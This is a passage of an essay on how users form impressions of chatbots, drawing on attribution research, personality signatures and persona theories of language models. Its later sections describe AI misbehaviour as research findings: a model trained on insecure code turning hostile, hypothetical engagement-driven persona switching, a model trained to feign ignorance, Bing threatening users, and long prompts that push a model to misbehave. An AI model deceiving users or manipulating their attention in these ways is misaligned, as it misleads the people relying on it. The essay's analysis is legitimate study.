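Participants inferred an attitude from the speech for both speakers, but much more strongly for the robot. Across chosen and assigned speeches, the side argued explained 58% of the variation in the attitudes they attributed to the robot and 23% for the human. Assigning the side hardly narrowed the gap between the attitudes attributed to the robot when it argued opposite sides. It narrowed the same gap for the human by about a third, but this could be chance, since the effect of choice was not statistically significant overall. Participants were also more confident about what the robot believed (4.95 out of 7, against 4.42 for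 the human), and no less confident about assigned speeches than chosen ones.

Participants excused the robot for giving an assigned speech, but still believed that it meant what it said. When the robot spoke against legalisation, they formed a better impression of it if it had been assigned that side (4.71 out of 7) than if it had chosen it (3.91). Assignment did not improve their impression of the human in the same way.

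Edwards and Edwards suggest that this result may arise because people think a robot's attitude is simply whatever it has been programmed to say. A human who reads out an assigned speech can privately disagree with it, but a robot may have no private view. Participants who reason this way would be giving the situation so much weight that it replaces the disposition, which would produce the same ratings as ignoring the situation completely. Edwards and Edwards are therefore reluctant to call the result an error.

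Participants' prior expectations may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. About 91% of Americans favour legal medical marijuana, so a participant who heard a human argue against it on assignment had good reason to think the speaker probably supported it anyway. Participants had no similar figure for robots. The ratings fit this explanation well. For assigned speeches, the robot's scores are almost equally far from the midpoint of 4, at 1.63 above and 1.52 below, as one would expect if observers had no prior idea of its view. The human's scores are shifted towards support, and the two speakers' scores differ mainly when they argue the unpopular side.

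Asking participants what the robot would say tomorrow if it were assigned the opposite speech would help separate these explanations. Two participants might both rate the robot at 2.5, one because she believes it was programmed to oppose legalisation and the other because he believes it has convictions. She would expect a cheerful speech in favour, while he might wrongly expect some reluctance.

### Whether the inference is a mistake

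Walker, Smith and Vul (2015) argue in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world* that observers can reasonably infer a little even from constrained behaviour, and that this also applies to the original Castro result. They note that when the psychologist Sherman asked university students to write an essay in favour of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% did so. Students who comply are likely to be a little more sympathetic to the policy than those who refuse.

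Their model gives the situation a strength *s* and the person a disposition *d*. Positive values favour the action and negative values work against it:

probability of the action = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + d))

Walker and colleagues illustrate this with visitors to a museum that asks for donations. Suppose half of visitors would donate if left alone, with individual generosity varying around that average. If somebody donates when nobody is watching (*s* = 0), the best estimate of their disposition is 0.39, which means they would donate unprompted about 60% of the time. If an attendant was standing over them warning that the museum was about to go bankrupt (*s* = 3), the estimate is only 0.08, or about 52%. If the visitor was broke and had to choose between donating and lunch (*s* = −3), it is 0.75, or about 68%. The estimate after a donation under pressure is small but never quite zero.

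They then applied the model to the Castro experiment, assuming that about 70% of people opposed Castro and that a neutral person would write the assigned essay 88% of the time. With these figures, an ideal reasoner makes much the same judgements as the students, and still infers a writer's attitude from an assigned essay, though less strongly than from a freely chosen one.

Walker and colleagues chose these figures because they were plausible and fitted the data, so this shows only that the students *could* have been reasoning well. Morris and Larrick provided better evidence in 1995, when they repeated the Castro experiment and also asked participants how likely people with different views were to write each essay. According to *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, the attitudes participants attributed to the writer were consistent with their own estimates.

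The model also explains a result that doesn't fit well with the idea that people simply overrate dispositions. In 1982 Quattrone told participants an essay writer's existing opinion on legalising marijuana and asked how much pressure the experiment had put on the writer. Participants inferred some pressure even when the writer's own opinion was enough to explain the essay. This mirror image of the Castro result makes sense if people treat both situations and dispositions as influences that make an action more likely without guaranteeing it.

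However, consistent judgements can still be wrong. Jennings, whose own model also reproduces the Castro results, points to experiments in which participants judged essays that other participants had actually written on assignment. They attributed attitudes closer to the positions in the essays than to the writers' reported beliefs. The observers' logic may have been sound, but they seem to have started from a false premise about how strongly an assignment affects what people write. Walker and colleagues therefore defend people's reasoning better than their conclusions, and a chatbot user needs correct conclusions to predict what the model will do next.

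### When the observer wrote the request

Pepper delivered a fixed script to people who had not asked for it, whereas a chatbot user often writes a request and gets a reply composed to fit it. Some of these differences strengthen the case for applying the robot result to chatbots, and others weaken it.

Users who ask a model to play a role at least know that they asked for it. The questioners in the quiz game also knew how the performance came about, and they were the ones who did not overrate it. But readers of the Castro essays still took the essays as evidence of the writers' views when they knew the positions had been assigned, even if they had just written an assigned essay themselves. A user who remembers asking for a savage editor still has to take that request into account when interpreting the next answer.

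People who read somebody else's conversation with a chatbot, perhaps in a screenshot, are in a weaker position. The request may be missing, and even if it is there, it might mislead them. *Where Leading Questions Can Lead* (Swann, Giuliano and Wegner, 1982) argues that observers who hear a leading question may assume that the questioner had some evidence for asking it. Somebody who hears "When did you start to hate your job?" may conclude, before hearing the answer, that the person hates the job. Similarly, a reader who sees a user tell a chatbot to "stop being so cold" may assume that it had been cold.

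Drawing some inferences about a chatbot from its replies is more reasonable than it was for Pepper, because the model composes them and fills in whatever the request left open. Pepper added only a voice and gestures to its script, so its speech could reveal only what the scriptwriters had put there. But Pepper has a face and a body, and some evidence suggests that people attribute more of a mind to robots and avatars with more human features. A plain text chatbot might therefore prompt weaker inferences than Pepper did, while a companion app with an animated face might prompt similar ones.

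The defence by Walker and colleagues is least convincing for harmless role-play. It relies on the performer being able to refuse, and a modern chatbot almost never refuses to play a pirate or a harsh editor. If a neutral performer would comply 99% of the time, their formula gives a best estimate of about 0.02 for the disposition, compared with 0.39 when there is no pressure. A user who knows how rarely the chatbot refuses, and still expects savagery in the answer about ibuprofen, cannot justify this by being unsure how strong the request was. It is much more reasonable for a user who meets a warm character in a companion app to suspect that some of the warmth comes from the model, because they cannot tell whether a system prompt asked for it.

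## How people make sense of a partner who varies

People behave differently in different settings, and their friends still learn what to expect of them. A man can be patient with his children and curt with his brother, and a neighbour who has seen both doesn't conclude that he has no character. If people can get to know a human partner who varies, then variation alone cannot be what stops users from forming a model of a chatbot that plays a pirate one hour and a doctor the next.

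People's behavior varies more between situations than psychologists once expected. In the 1920s Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of how outgoing 51 boys were in 21 situations at a summer camp, including how much each boy talked at meals. Mischel (2004) recounts in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14, so a boy who was talkative at meals might well be quiet elsewhere. Other researchers got similar results for the next fifty years, although nearly everyone still felt that people have stable characters.

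Many psychologists responded by averaging each person's behaviour over many situations, which reveals lasting differences between people. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, compare these averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but it helps little in predicting the weather on a particular day.

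### A pattern that stays the same

Mischel and Shoda proposed that much of what lasts in a personality is its if-then signature, the pattern linking situations to behaviour.

Bonnefon (2010), in *Deduction from If-Then Personality Signatures*, gives the example of Betty, a student who is friendly with professors and unfriendly with fellow students. Suppose she has a classmate, Anna, who does the opposite, and that somebody scores their friendliness out of ten:

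| Student | With professors | With fellow students | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betty | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Anna | 2 | 8 | 5 |

The two are equally friendly on average, but anyone who had met both could tell them apart. A classmate who expected Betty's average of 5 would be off by three points every time they saw her.

In Mischel and Shoda's theory, a person notices certain features of a situation and interprets them. The interpretation activates some of the person's beliefs, feelings and goals, which activate others and lead to a plan and then an action. People differ in which thoughts come to mind easily and in how those thoughts connect. Betty, for example, might see a professor as someone who can help her, which activates the goal of making a good impression. Seeing another student activates neither that thought nor that goal. Her behaviour therefore varies with the company she is in, even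 though the connections that produce it stay the same.

Mischel and Shoda tested whether such a system could work by simulating 100 people in 15 situations. The simulated people differed only in their connections, and most showed a stable pattern of variation. Some were also higher on average than others, although the program had no component for a general trait. A partner can therefore seem friendly overall without having a component for friendliness.

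Shoda, Mischel and Wright's team gathered evidence from real people at another summer camp, one for children with behaviour problems, where they observed each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. They recorded how the children, aged 7 to 13, reacted when another child teased them or approached them in a friendly way, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them. They then scored each child's reactions against what was normal in that situation. This removed patterns that almost all children share, such as being more aggressive when teased than when praised, and left what was specific to each child.

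Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than the other children after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child made a friendly approach. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not especially so after a warning. To test whether such patterns lasted, the researchers split the observations into two sets and correlated each child's pattern in one with the pattern in the other. If the variation were random, the average correlation would be about zero. It was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. The patterns were real but fairly weak for some kinds of behaviour, even with more observation than most people ever give an acquaintance.

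These patterns may also be what people have in mind when they call someone consistent. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students. Those who had described themselves as consistently conscientious were no more consistent than the rest from one situation to another. But their if-then patterns were much more stable over time, with an average correlation near 0.5, than those of students who thought themselves inconsistent, which had almost no stability.

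### How observers use the pattern

Kammrath, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel (2005), in *Incorporating If ... Then ... Signatures in Person Perception*, report three studies of whether ordinary observers think in this way. In the first, participants associated five common trait words, including "friendly" and "shy", with characteristic if-then patterns. In the second, participants were given a person's stable pattern, used it to infer the person's motives, and inferred the person's traits from those motives. The third extended the test to the Big Five, the broad traits such as extraversion and agreeableness that psychologists often use to describe personality. Together, the studies indicate that people regularly consider how a person and a situation combine.

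For example, people who are told that Betty is friendly to professors and unfriendly to students tend to infer that she is a "kiss-up" who flatters her superiors to get extra attention. People who are told instead that she is a kiss-up can work out this pattern themselves. Knowing her motive is useful because it lets an observer guess how she will act in new situations, such as meeting a visiting dean.

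This complicates the evidence for the correspondence bias. Readers of the Castro essays saw one behaviour in one situation, which cannot reveal a pattern. Mischel argues that most experiments on person perception have this limitation, and that people who see someone in several situations use the differences between them as clues. He cites work by Plaks and colleagues in which stable variation made a personality seem more coherent. But the television viewers who watched one actor play two opposite characters still judged him by the last scene. Two scenes may have been too few to suggest a pattern, or the viewers may have had no reason to look for one.

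Motivation seems to matter. Chen-Idson and Mischel found in *The personality of familiar and significant people* (2001) that as people become more familiar with somebody, they describe that person less in broad terms such as "aggressive" and more in terms of goals and ways of seeing things, but only when the person is important in their lives. If users treat chatbots similarly, someone who talks to a companion app every night might work out how its behavior varies with the situation, while someone who uses a chatbot for the occasional email might only ever describe it in broad terms such as "polite".

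Even close friends vary in how well they know each other's signatures. In *What It Pays to Know About a Close Other*, Friesen and Kammrath (2011) gave pairs of friends a list of 72 potentially annoying behaviours. Each friend rated how much every behaviour bothered them and how much they thought it bothered the other. Friends with more accurate knowledge tended to have less conflict and a deeper friendship. The pairs had been friends for more than four years on average, yet according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is "If-Then" Insight the Key to Lasting Friendship?*, their accuracy varied widely, and some people had little idea what annoyed their friend. Friesen's *What Pushes Your Buttons?* (2010) reports a second study, in which accuracy was again associated with depth and support but not with how much conflict the friend felt. Hardly anyone in that study said they had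 changed their behaviour to avoid annoying their friend, so people can apparently know a friend's signature without acting on it.

When people know little about somebody, they may assume that the person is otherwise like them. Bonnefon gave participants simple logic problems, such as "If Alice steals something, she feels very badly. Alice steals something", and asked whether it was correct to conclude that Alice feels bad. The conclusion follows logically regardless of the reader's personality. But across three experiments with about 870 people, participants favoured conclusions that matched their own personality, though the effect was small (correlations between 0.12 and 0.15). Similarly, a user who would stop joking the moment a friend mentioned medication might assume that a chatbot will stop playing the ship's doctor when the user asks a real medical question.

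### Learning a chatbot's signature

None of these studies involved chatbots, but they suggest that users can learn a chatbot's signature only if they can see what triggers a change, the pattern repeats, and a single motive explains it.

In the evening example, most triggers are easy to see. The user typed the request for a savage editor, so they know why the tone changed. Triggers in a system prompt are harder to see. Suppose a company uses the prompt to make its companion app more affectionate whenever a user mentions being alone. The user sees the affection come and go but not the rule behind it, and may attribute the changes to the app's moods.

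People can miss a trigger even when it is in plain view. The camp researchers sorted behaviour by the features that children and staff mentioned when describing each other, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses", rather than by place, such as the dining hall or the woodworking class. They did so because a pattern appears only if the observer sorts situations by something that affects the person. The user with the sore back probably divides the evening into fiction and real life. But the model's reply depends on the whole conversation, which still includes the ship's doctor's confident prescriptions when the user asks about ibuprofen. If those earlier lines affect the answer, the user may never make the connection, even though the lines are just further up the screen.

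The model would remain somewhat unpredictable even if the user sorted the situations correctly. Mischel and Shoda accept that this is true of people, because someone who meets the same colleague in the same office on two days is never in quite the same state of mind.

Repetition is plentiful for some parts of the pattern and scarce for others. The user has asked for a voice and received it many times. They have asked a real medical question straight after a scene with a fictional doctor perhaps once, or never. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a short record, shows how much this matters. If the user starts with no idea how often the chatbot drops a character for a serious question, and has seen it do so on all *n* occasions so far, then:

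probability that it will do so next time = (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

One success gives a probability of 0.67, three give 0.80 and ten give 0.92. A probability of 0.67 would be enough to decide whether to continue a story, but a weak basis for deciding whether to take a tablet. The formula also assumes that the occasions are alike. If a chatbot stopped playing a pirate to answer a question about tax, the user still can't infer how it will answer a medical question after playing a doctor, because the role and the question then cover the same subject.

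A single motive, doing what it is asked, accounts for the model's email, savage review and doctor's diagnoses, even though they have little in common. A wish to hurt writers would account only for the review. A user who sees the model as doing what it is asked has no inconsistency to explain, just as Betty stops being puzzling once an observer knows what she is after.

### Whether "it does what it is asked" predicts enough

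"It does what it is asked" has several advantages as a signature. Users can see most of the requests, the pattern repeats constantly, and a person could believe it for years without needing to revise it. Someone who wants help with emails and stories may need no other mental model.

This pattern fits almost every chatbot, but it is just as useful as a distinctive one for predicting what a particular chatbot will do, which is mostly what a user wants to know. It is arguably not a signature, though. The camp researchers wanted to find out how one child differed from another, so their scoring would have removed it, along with other patterns that most people share, such as being more cheerful at parties than at funerals.

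The main weakness of explaining the chatbot's behavior as compliance is that requests leave so much open. Suppose a user tells the chatbot to play a ship's doctor and later asks whether another dose of ibuprofen is safe. The chatbot could answer as the doctor with a hearty yes, or as the default assistant with a warning about blood pressure tablets, and either reply would do what the user asked. The request to play the doctor also still applies, because the user never told the chatbot to stop. A user who knows only that the chatbot complies cannot tell which request it will prioritize or what it will add unasked.

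A user can get around part of this by being explicit. If they write that the scene is over, that the question is real and that they want to know about interactions with their other tablets, they are requesting behaviour they could otherwise only guess at, and the signature predicts requested behaviour well. This works only for someone who already suspects that the tablets matter. Someone who doesn't know that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure depends on the model to bring it up, and would need a signature that covered what the model volunteers.

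### Two characters on one model

Researchers have only recently begun to look for such patterns in language models. *Beyond Static Personas*, published in April 2026, observed that methods for giving models a personality generally treated it as fixed, and that nobody had systematically studied how a model's persona and its situation interact. Later that year, in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, Brennan and Cheong (2026) described seventeen characters that ran on the same model with the same tools, memory settings and chat interface, and differed only in their written descriptions. They gave the characters a standard set of prompts, then closely compared a sceptic who uses humour to resist exploitation with a warm, earnest character.

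The two sounded nothing alike, but on two requests for advice they recommended much the same things:

| The user's problem | Advice from both | Added by the sceptic | Added by the earnest character |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to give honest feedback on a friend's weak novel | Ask whether she wants feedback or validation; be honest without being brutal; start with what works; give specific notes; soften if she needs encouragement | Have a harder conversation if the stakes are high | A reason for starting with strengths; a question about the user's situation |
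| A coworker keeps taking credit for the user's work | Don't let it go; talk to them calmly and directly; a script for asking for credit | Work out whether they are careless or malicious; document the evidence; take it to a manager | None |

Brennan and Cheong conclude that the main advice comes from the shared model and that the persona affects the details. They read the sceptic's additions as an if-then signature, since most of them concern what to do if things turn out worse than expected, which fits a character wary of exploitation. The sceptic also offered to step out of character if the user's problem was real.

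All seventeen characters correctly answered questions with checkable answers, such as one about the Great Wall of China, but they differed in what they volunteered. Asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character written as an advanced physics student mentioned that many computer programs give a slightly different result because of how they store decimals.

This is encouraging for a user who assumes that the same adviser is behind every voice, but important advice can be at the edges, where the characters differ. Someone whose coworker is deliberately stealing credit might benefit more from keeping evidence than from anything the two characters agreed on. In the ibuprofen case, the ship's doctor might leave out the blood pressure warning if it belongs to the edges rather than to the core, which any character should give.

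Users would probably find it hard to tell, from how a model sounds, what stays the same across its roles and what changes. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's apparent Big Five traits changed with its role and style of expression even when its personality instructions stayed the same. A user who relied on such impressions could think they had consulted two quite different advisers when most of the advice was identical.

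Brennan and Cheong call their observations illustrative, and the evidence for a signature is thin. Each character answered each prompt only once, whereas the camp researchers could call a pattern stable only because they had seen the same child in the same kind of situation many times. Each character also answered all its prompts in one conversation, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones. The characters often recognised that they were taking a test, and the sceptic remarked on a "lightning round" of scenarios. Later runs repeat every prompt several times in fresh conversations, which should help separate the persona's effect from chance.

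The comparison also covers only one model. Starting with what works and talking calmly to a coworker are standard advice, and characters built on another company's model might well have offered it too. In that case, the shared core would come from the questions as much as from the model. The study included no users either, so it doesn't show whether someone who had talked to the sceptic for a week would come to expect the advice about keeping evidence.

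## Whether the partner is the model, the assistant or the character

Brennan and Cheong's seventeen characters all ran on one model, and the two they compared most closely gave much the same advice in very different voices. A user who had talked to the sceptic might describe their partner as wary and funny, while an engineer reading the same conversation might describe a program that gives standard advice about coworkers. Both would be right, because the user would be describing the character and the engineer would be describing the program that produced it.

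### Three things a user could mean

When a user asks what a chatbot is like, "it" could be the trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns any text into probabilities for what comes next. It could also be the default assistant, or the character who happens to be speaking. In the evening with the email, the short story and the ibuprofen, each has its own description and leads to its own forecast:

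| Subject | What it is like | What to expect when the user asks about ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Able to write as a critic, a doctor or almost anyone else | It can probably produce the warning about blood pressure, but may not |
| Default assistant | Polite, informative and fairly careful | A plain reply that mentions the blood pressure tablets |
| Ship's doctor | Brisk and always certain | A hearty yes |

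The description of the network lists abilities rather than manners, because the same network produces both the courtesy and the savagery.

People switch between such subjects without noticing. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023) discusses a study in which 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with the humanoid robot Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said that Robovie had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell Robovie. These answers are consistent if "Robovie" meant a character in the first question and a machine in the second.

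### One character or many at once

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) starts from how the network produces text. The network gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A simple chatbot starts with hidden text that describes a helpful assistant and may include sample dialogue. The most plausible continuation is then whatever such an assistant would say, so the program plays the assistant the same way it would play a pirate.

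On this view, a chatbot's output is role-play "all the way down", with no true voice underneath. A user who provokes it into making threats has shown only that the network can also produce threatening characters, because it learned from text that is full of them.

In the simple version of this account, the chatbot plays a single character. Shanahan and colleagues think that is often good enough, but it suggests an actor who has studied the part beforehand. They therefore offer a second version, in which the chatbot is more like an improviser and maintains a *superposition*, a range of possible characters that fit the conversation so far, some more probable than others.

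They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. With some objects filled in, it goes like this:

1. The user asks the chatbot to think of an object without naming it. A human player would choose something, perhaps a teaspoon, and remember it. The chatbot says it is ready but has not chosen anything.
2. The user asks whether the object is alive, and the chatbot says no. This rules out animals and plants, but teaspoons, thimbles and lighthouses all remain possible.
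3. The user asks whether it would fit in a shoebox, and the chatbot says yes. This rules out the lighthouse.
4. The user gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot says "a teaspoon", which fits everything it has said.
5. The user presses the button that regenerates the last reply. This time the chatbot says "a thimble", which fits equally well.

A player who had chosen a teaspoon at the start would have named it both times. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could do the same by writing the object down in hidden notes. Many chatbots now write hidden notes before replying, so a user who tries the game today may get the same object twice if the chatbot keeps those notes.

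The role works like the hidden object. Each line of conversation rules out some characters and makes others more likely, but the chatbot need never settle on one. A simple way to write this is:

P(reply) = the sum, over all possible characters, of P(character given the conversation) × P(reply given the character)

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that when the user asks about ibuprofen, the conversation gives a weight of 0.7 to the careful assistant and 0.3 to the ship's doctor. The assistant would warn about blood pressure 95% of the time and the doctor 40%. The warning then appears in 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 78.5% of replies. If the user first writes that the story is over and this raises the assistant's weight to 0.98, the figure becomes about 94%. The weights describe only behaviour. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network contains anything like separate characters.

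Users can also regenerate a reply as a rough test of whether the chatbot is making something up. Shanahan and colleagues expect its answers to vary widely between attempts if it is, but hardly at all if it has absorbed a false or outdated fact. A model whose training text ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup might name France as champions every time. So a user who gets five matching replies about ibuprofen can conclude that the answer is stable, but not that it is accurate.

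This account has a large gap in its coverage of ordinary chatbots. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about *base models*, networks that have learned to predict text but have not been trained further to act as assistants. They say it is unclear how well the role-play picture applies after that further training. If the training makes one character far more likely than all the others, the default assistant may deserve special status after all.

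### A character that training selects

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, propose that users mostly talk to a character they call the Assistant. In their model, the network learns a huge range of characters by predicting text about real people, fiction and stories about robots. Later training selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines its personality. The researchers are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but think it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, much as a reader does with a character in a novel.

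The best evidence Marks and colleagues offer comes from training that had unexpected effects. Researchers trained a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code, and it began to express a desire to harm humans in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues reason that a malicious character might slip security holes into someone's program without being asked, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious character in general.

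The effect disappeared when researchers used the same code but changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying teaches the child to bully.

Training on requested behaviour seems to change the Assistant's character much less than training on the same behaviour when it was not requested, which closely resembles the discounting principle. But a user who asks for a savage editor is not retraining the network, so these experiments cannot show whether the editor's manner carries over into later replies in the same conversation.

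Lu and colleagues, whose work Marks and colleagues review, found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an assistant. The Assistant sits at one end, close to helpful human professionals. When the researchers pushed the activity away from that end, models seemed to stop identifying as AI assistants. The direction already existed before assistant training, as one would expect if training selects a character rather than building one from nothing.

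This account also helps explain some odd mistakes. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Probably no one trained it to say this. An assistant based largely on human characters might well mistakenly describe itself as human.

But some chatbot mistakes are not ones a human would make. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect, then that it was correct, and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying and failing to portray a coherent character, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. This may be right, but it makes their model hard to refute. If human-like behaviour supports the model and strange behaviour is treated as a failed portrayal, few replies could be evidence against it. Marks and colleagues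 accept that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their model.

### What else might shape the replies

Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant explains, and they set out a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature with its own aims, which wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. People in the field call this creature a *shoggoth*, after a monster in horror fiction. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims.

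An intermediate possibility is that the network might have learned a simple mechanism for choosing which character to play. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking. The network could learn to switch personas whenever a user's interest drops, until one of them revives it. The chatbot as a whole would then behave as if something were trying to hold the user's attention, even though no single persona was.

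Such switching could also mislead people without any character telling a lie. Marks and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play a liar. It might instead usually play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever somebody mentions the Olympics. Bob's denial would be sincere, but a user who correctly judged both characters to be honest would still have a false idea of what the chatbot could tell them.

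The evidence does not clearly favour any of these pictures. In one test, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Heads would give Claude an easy probability problem, and tails would have it write a program to work out how best to poison a city's water. Claude had to continue the user's message rather than reply to it, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it tended to favour whichever result led to the task Claude prefers. Before assistant training, the network gave the two results about equal probability.

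The Assistant's preferences can evidently affect text that is not in the Assistant's voice. If they also affect other characters, the ship's doctor may be a little more careful than a doctor in a novel. However, Marks and colleagues note that the result is consistent either with the Assistant's traits affecting everything the network writes or with the network having preferences of its own. They did not find that their explanatory model became less useful during 2025, when companies greatly increased this later training, but they think it still could.

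A looser picture, drawn from long experience of talking to chatbots, divides a chatbot into three layers. The surface layer consists of reflexes that particular words or topics set off, like a customer saying "you too" when a waiter tells him to enjoy his meal. The middle layer is a character that stays fairly consistent, and the deepest is the network's general ability to predict text. Usually the deeper layers can override the shallower ones. For instance, a very long prompt full of invented examples of an assistant misbehaving can lead the network to continue the pattern against the assistant's normal character.

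The surface layer is a useful addition to the persona selection model. If a chatbot says "please consult a healthcare professional" whenever a drug comes up, the phrase may be a reflex and a poor guide to how carefully the chatbot considered the user's own tablets in the rest of the reply. However, the layers are metaphors rather than measured parts of a network. Somebody who expects three layers can probably find them in almost any conversation, and may even encourage the chatbot to talk as if it had them.

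### Statues, puppets and robots

Clark and Fischer argue that people already know how to deal with social robots because they have spent their lives around depictions. Someone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can truthfully say that it is marble from Carrara, that it is a statue, or that it is a young man about to fight Goliath. The first remark is about the raw object, the second about the object as a depiction, and the third about the character depicted.

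People can switch between these perspectives quickly. Clark and Fischer describe a robot called Smooth that brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One of the three, whom they call Beth, raised her glass slightly and answered "Cheers", although the robot had no arms and could not drink. She then spoke to her friends in Danish while still looking at the robot, which would have been rude in front of a person. Clark and Fischer say she was *engaging* with the character while *appreciating* that it was a depiction.

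Not everyone plays along with a robot's character. In the Robovie study, 97% of people returned the robot's greeting, compared with 78% when the robot Smooth greeted people in a concert hall lobby and 40% when a talking wheelchair greeted them in a laboratory. People also look for whoever is responsible for a depiction. If a robot dents a car, the owner will seek damages from the company behind it, regardless of how charming the robot's character is.

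For a chatbot, the raw object would be the network and the machines it runs on, the depiction would be the words on the screen, and the character would be the ship's doctor. The default assistant is harder to place. It is a character too, but when it introduces the doctor and later drops him, it seems more like a character who is performing another character.

In a commentary published alongside Clark and Fischer's article, Tom Ziemke and Sam Thellman think the account works well for an actor such as Mark Hamill, whom viewers can easily tell apart from Luke Skywalker. They think it works less well for Kermit the Frog, because it is unclear what anyone gains by separating the Kermit who depicts from the Kermit who is depicted. The ship's doctor is like Skywalker, since the user knows that somebody or something else is playing him. The default assistant is more like Kermit, because "Claude"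 is the name of both the product and the character, and few users have a reason to separate them.

Malle and Zhao (2023) object that Clark and Fischer conflate a claim about what robots are with one about how people think of them. A robot could be a depiction even if its owner believes it is a social being. *Autonomous social robots are real in the mind's eye of many* (2023) argues that people do see robots as agents in their own right. If so, Clark and Fischer's account describes a skill that people have but don't always use.

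In another commentary on Clark and Fischer, Britta Wrede, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and Sören Krach argue that a breakdown, such as a robot suddenly stopping, makes people think about the machine. They cite a study in which people who saw a robot as more human-like understood its errors less well. A chatbot's slip from one character into another is rarely so visible. The reply about ibuprofen will be fluent whichever character shapes it, so the user may have no reason to think about the program.

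### Make-believe with a purpose

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, applies a similar idea to chatbots themselves. Most philosophical theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's output means nothing, because the program doesn't intend to communicate. Yet people often learn things from chatbots. Mallory proposes that users play a game of make-believe in which a fictional speaker produces the words, and that within the game the words have their usual meaning.

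Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory doubts that it was. If she had believed DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. She may have wanted privacy while typing about personal matters, and been no more deluded than someone who cries at a play.

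Mallory borrows a distinction between two kinds of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. Children who pretend the carpet is lava care about the lava, and Walton calls this kind *content-oriented*. He calls the second kind *prop-oriented*. Somebody who explains that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot cares about Italy and mentions the boot only to describe it.

In the evening example, the scene with the ship's doctor is content-oriented because the user wants a good story, while the question about ibuprofen is prop-oriented because the user wants a fact about the real world. But the chatbot receives only text, so unless the user's words make this change of purpose clear, the reply may still belong to the story.

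Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, object that this theory treats an advanced chatbot much like a pocket calculator. Mallory does say that calculators are also props in a game of make-believe, and that better chatbots are just more convincing props. Williams and Bayne see a larger difference, because a modern chatbot can defend a claim, explain it and withdraw it if the user shows that it is wrong. They compare it to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day and is only partway to making assertions. Their objection matters for prediction because someone who thinks of a chatbot as a calculator would not expect it to change its answer when challenged.

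Make-believe also works better for facts than for apologies, according to *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025). If a chatbot "says" that a museum closes at five, the user can go along with the pretence and still learn the closing time. If it "apologises", the user learns only about a fictional speaker. Suppose the savage editor apologises for being too harsh. A friend who did so would probably be gentler next week. The chatbot may be gentler for the rest of the conversation, since the apology is now part of the text it continues, but the user has little reason to expect any change in a new conversation.

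Mallory accepts that some users are deluded, so his theory does not cover everybody. Knowing that something is a fiction also does not make it harmless. *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) agrees that the theory offers insight into how people deal with chatbots, but denies that it settles the ethical worries about them.

### What companies intend

Anthropic describes the character it wants users to meet in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI does the same in its Model Spec. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new example of what an AI assistant can be, since fiction offers so many bad ones, such as HAL 9000. Training is then supposed to bring out the character each document describes.

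A user can reasonably treat such a document as a clue to what the company is aiming for, and training towards an aim makes a company more likely to achieve it. But the document does not show that the company succeeded. Microsoft presumably wanted a friendly, polite assistant when it added a chatbot to Bing in February 2023, but Shanahan and colleagues recount that the chatbot reportedly told one user that it loved him and threatened others. The researchers who trained a model on insecure code did not set out to make it hostile to humanity either. Finding out whether an assistant keeps its intended values while playing a part requires testing its behaviour in many roles.

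### Which description helps a user predict

The accounts differ in how much they help a user predict what the chatbot will do next. Depiction and make-believe mainly explain the user's side of the conversation, such as how a sensible person can tease a pirate character while knowing that it is software. They are little help in predicting whether the pirate's next remark will be true.

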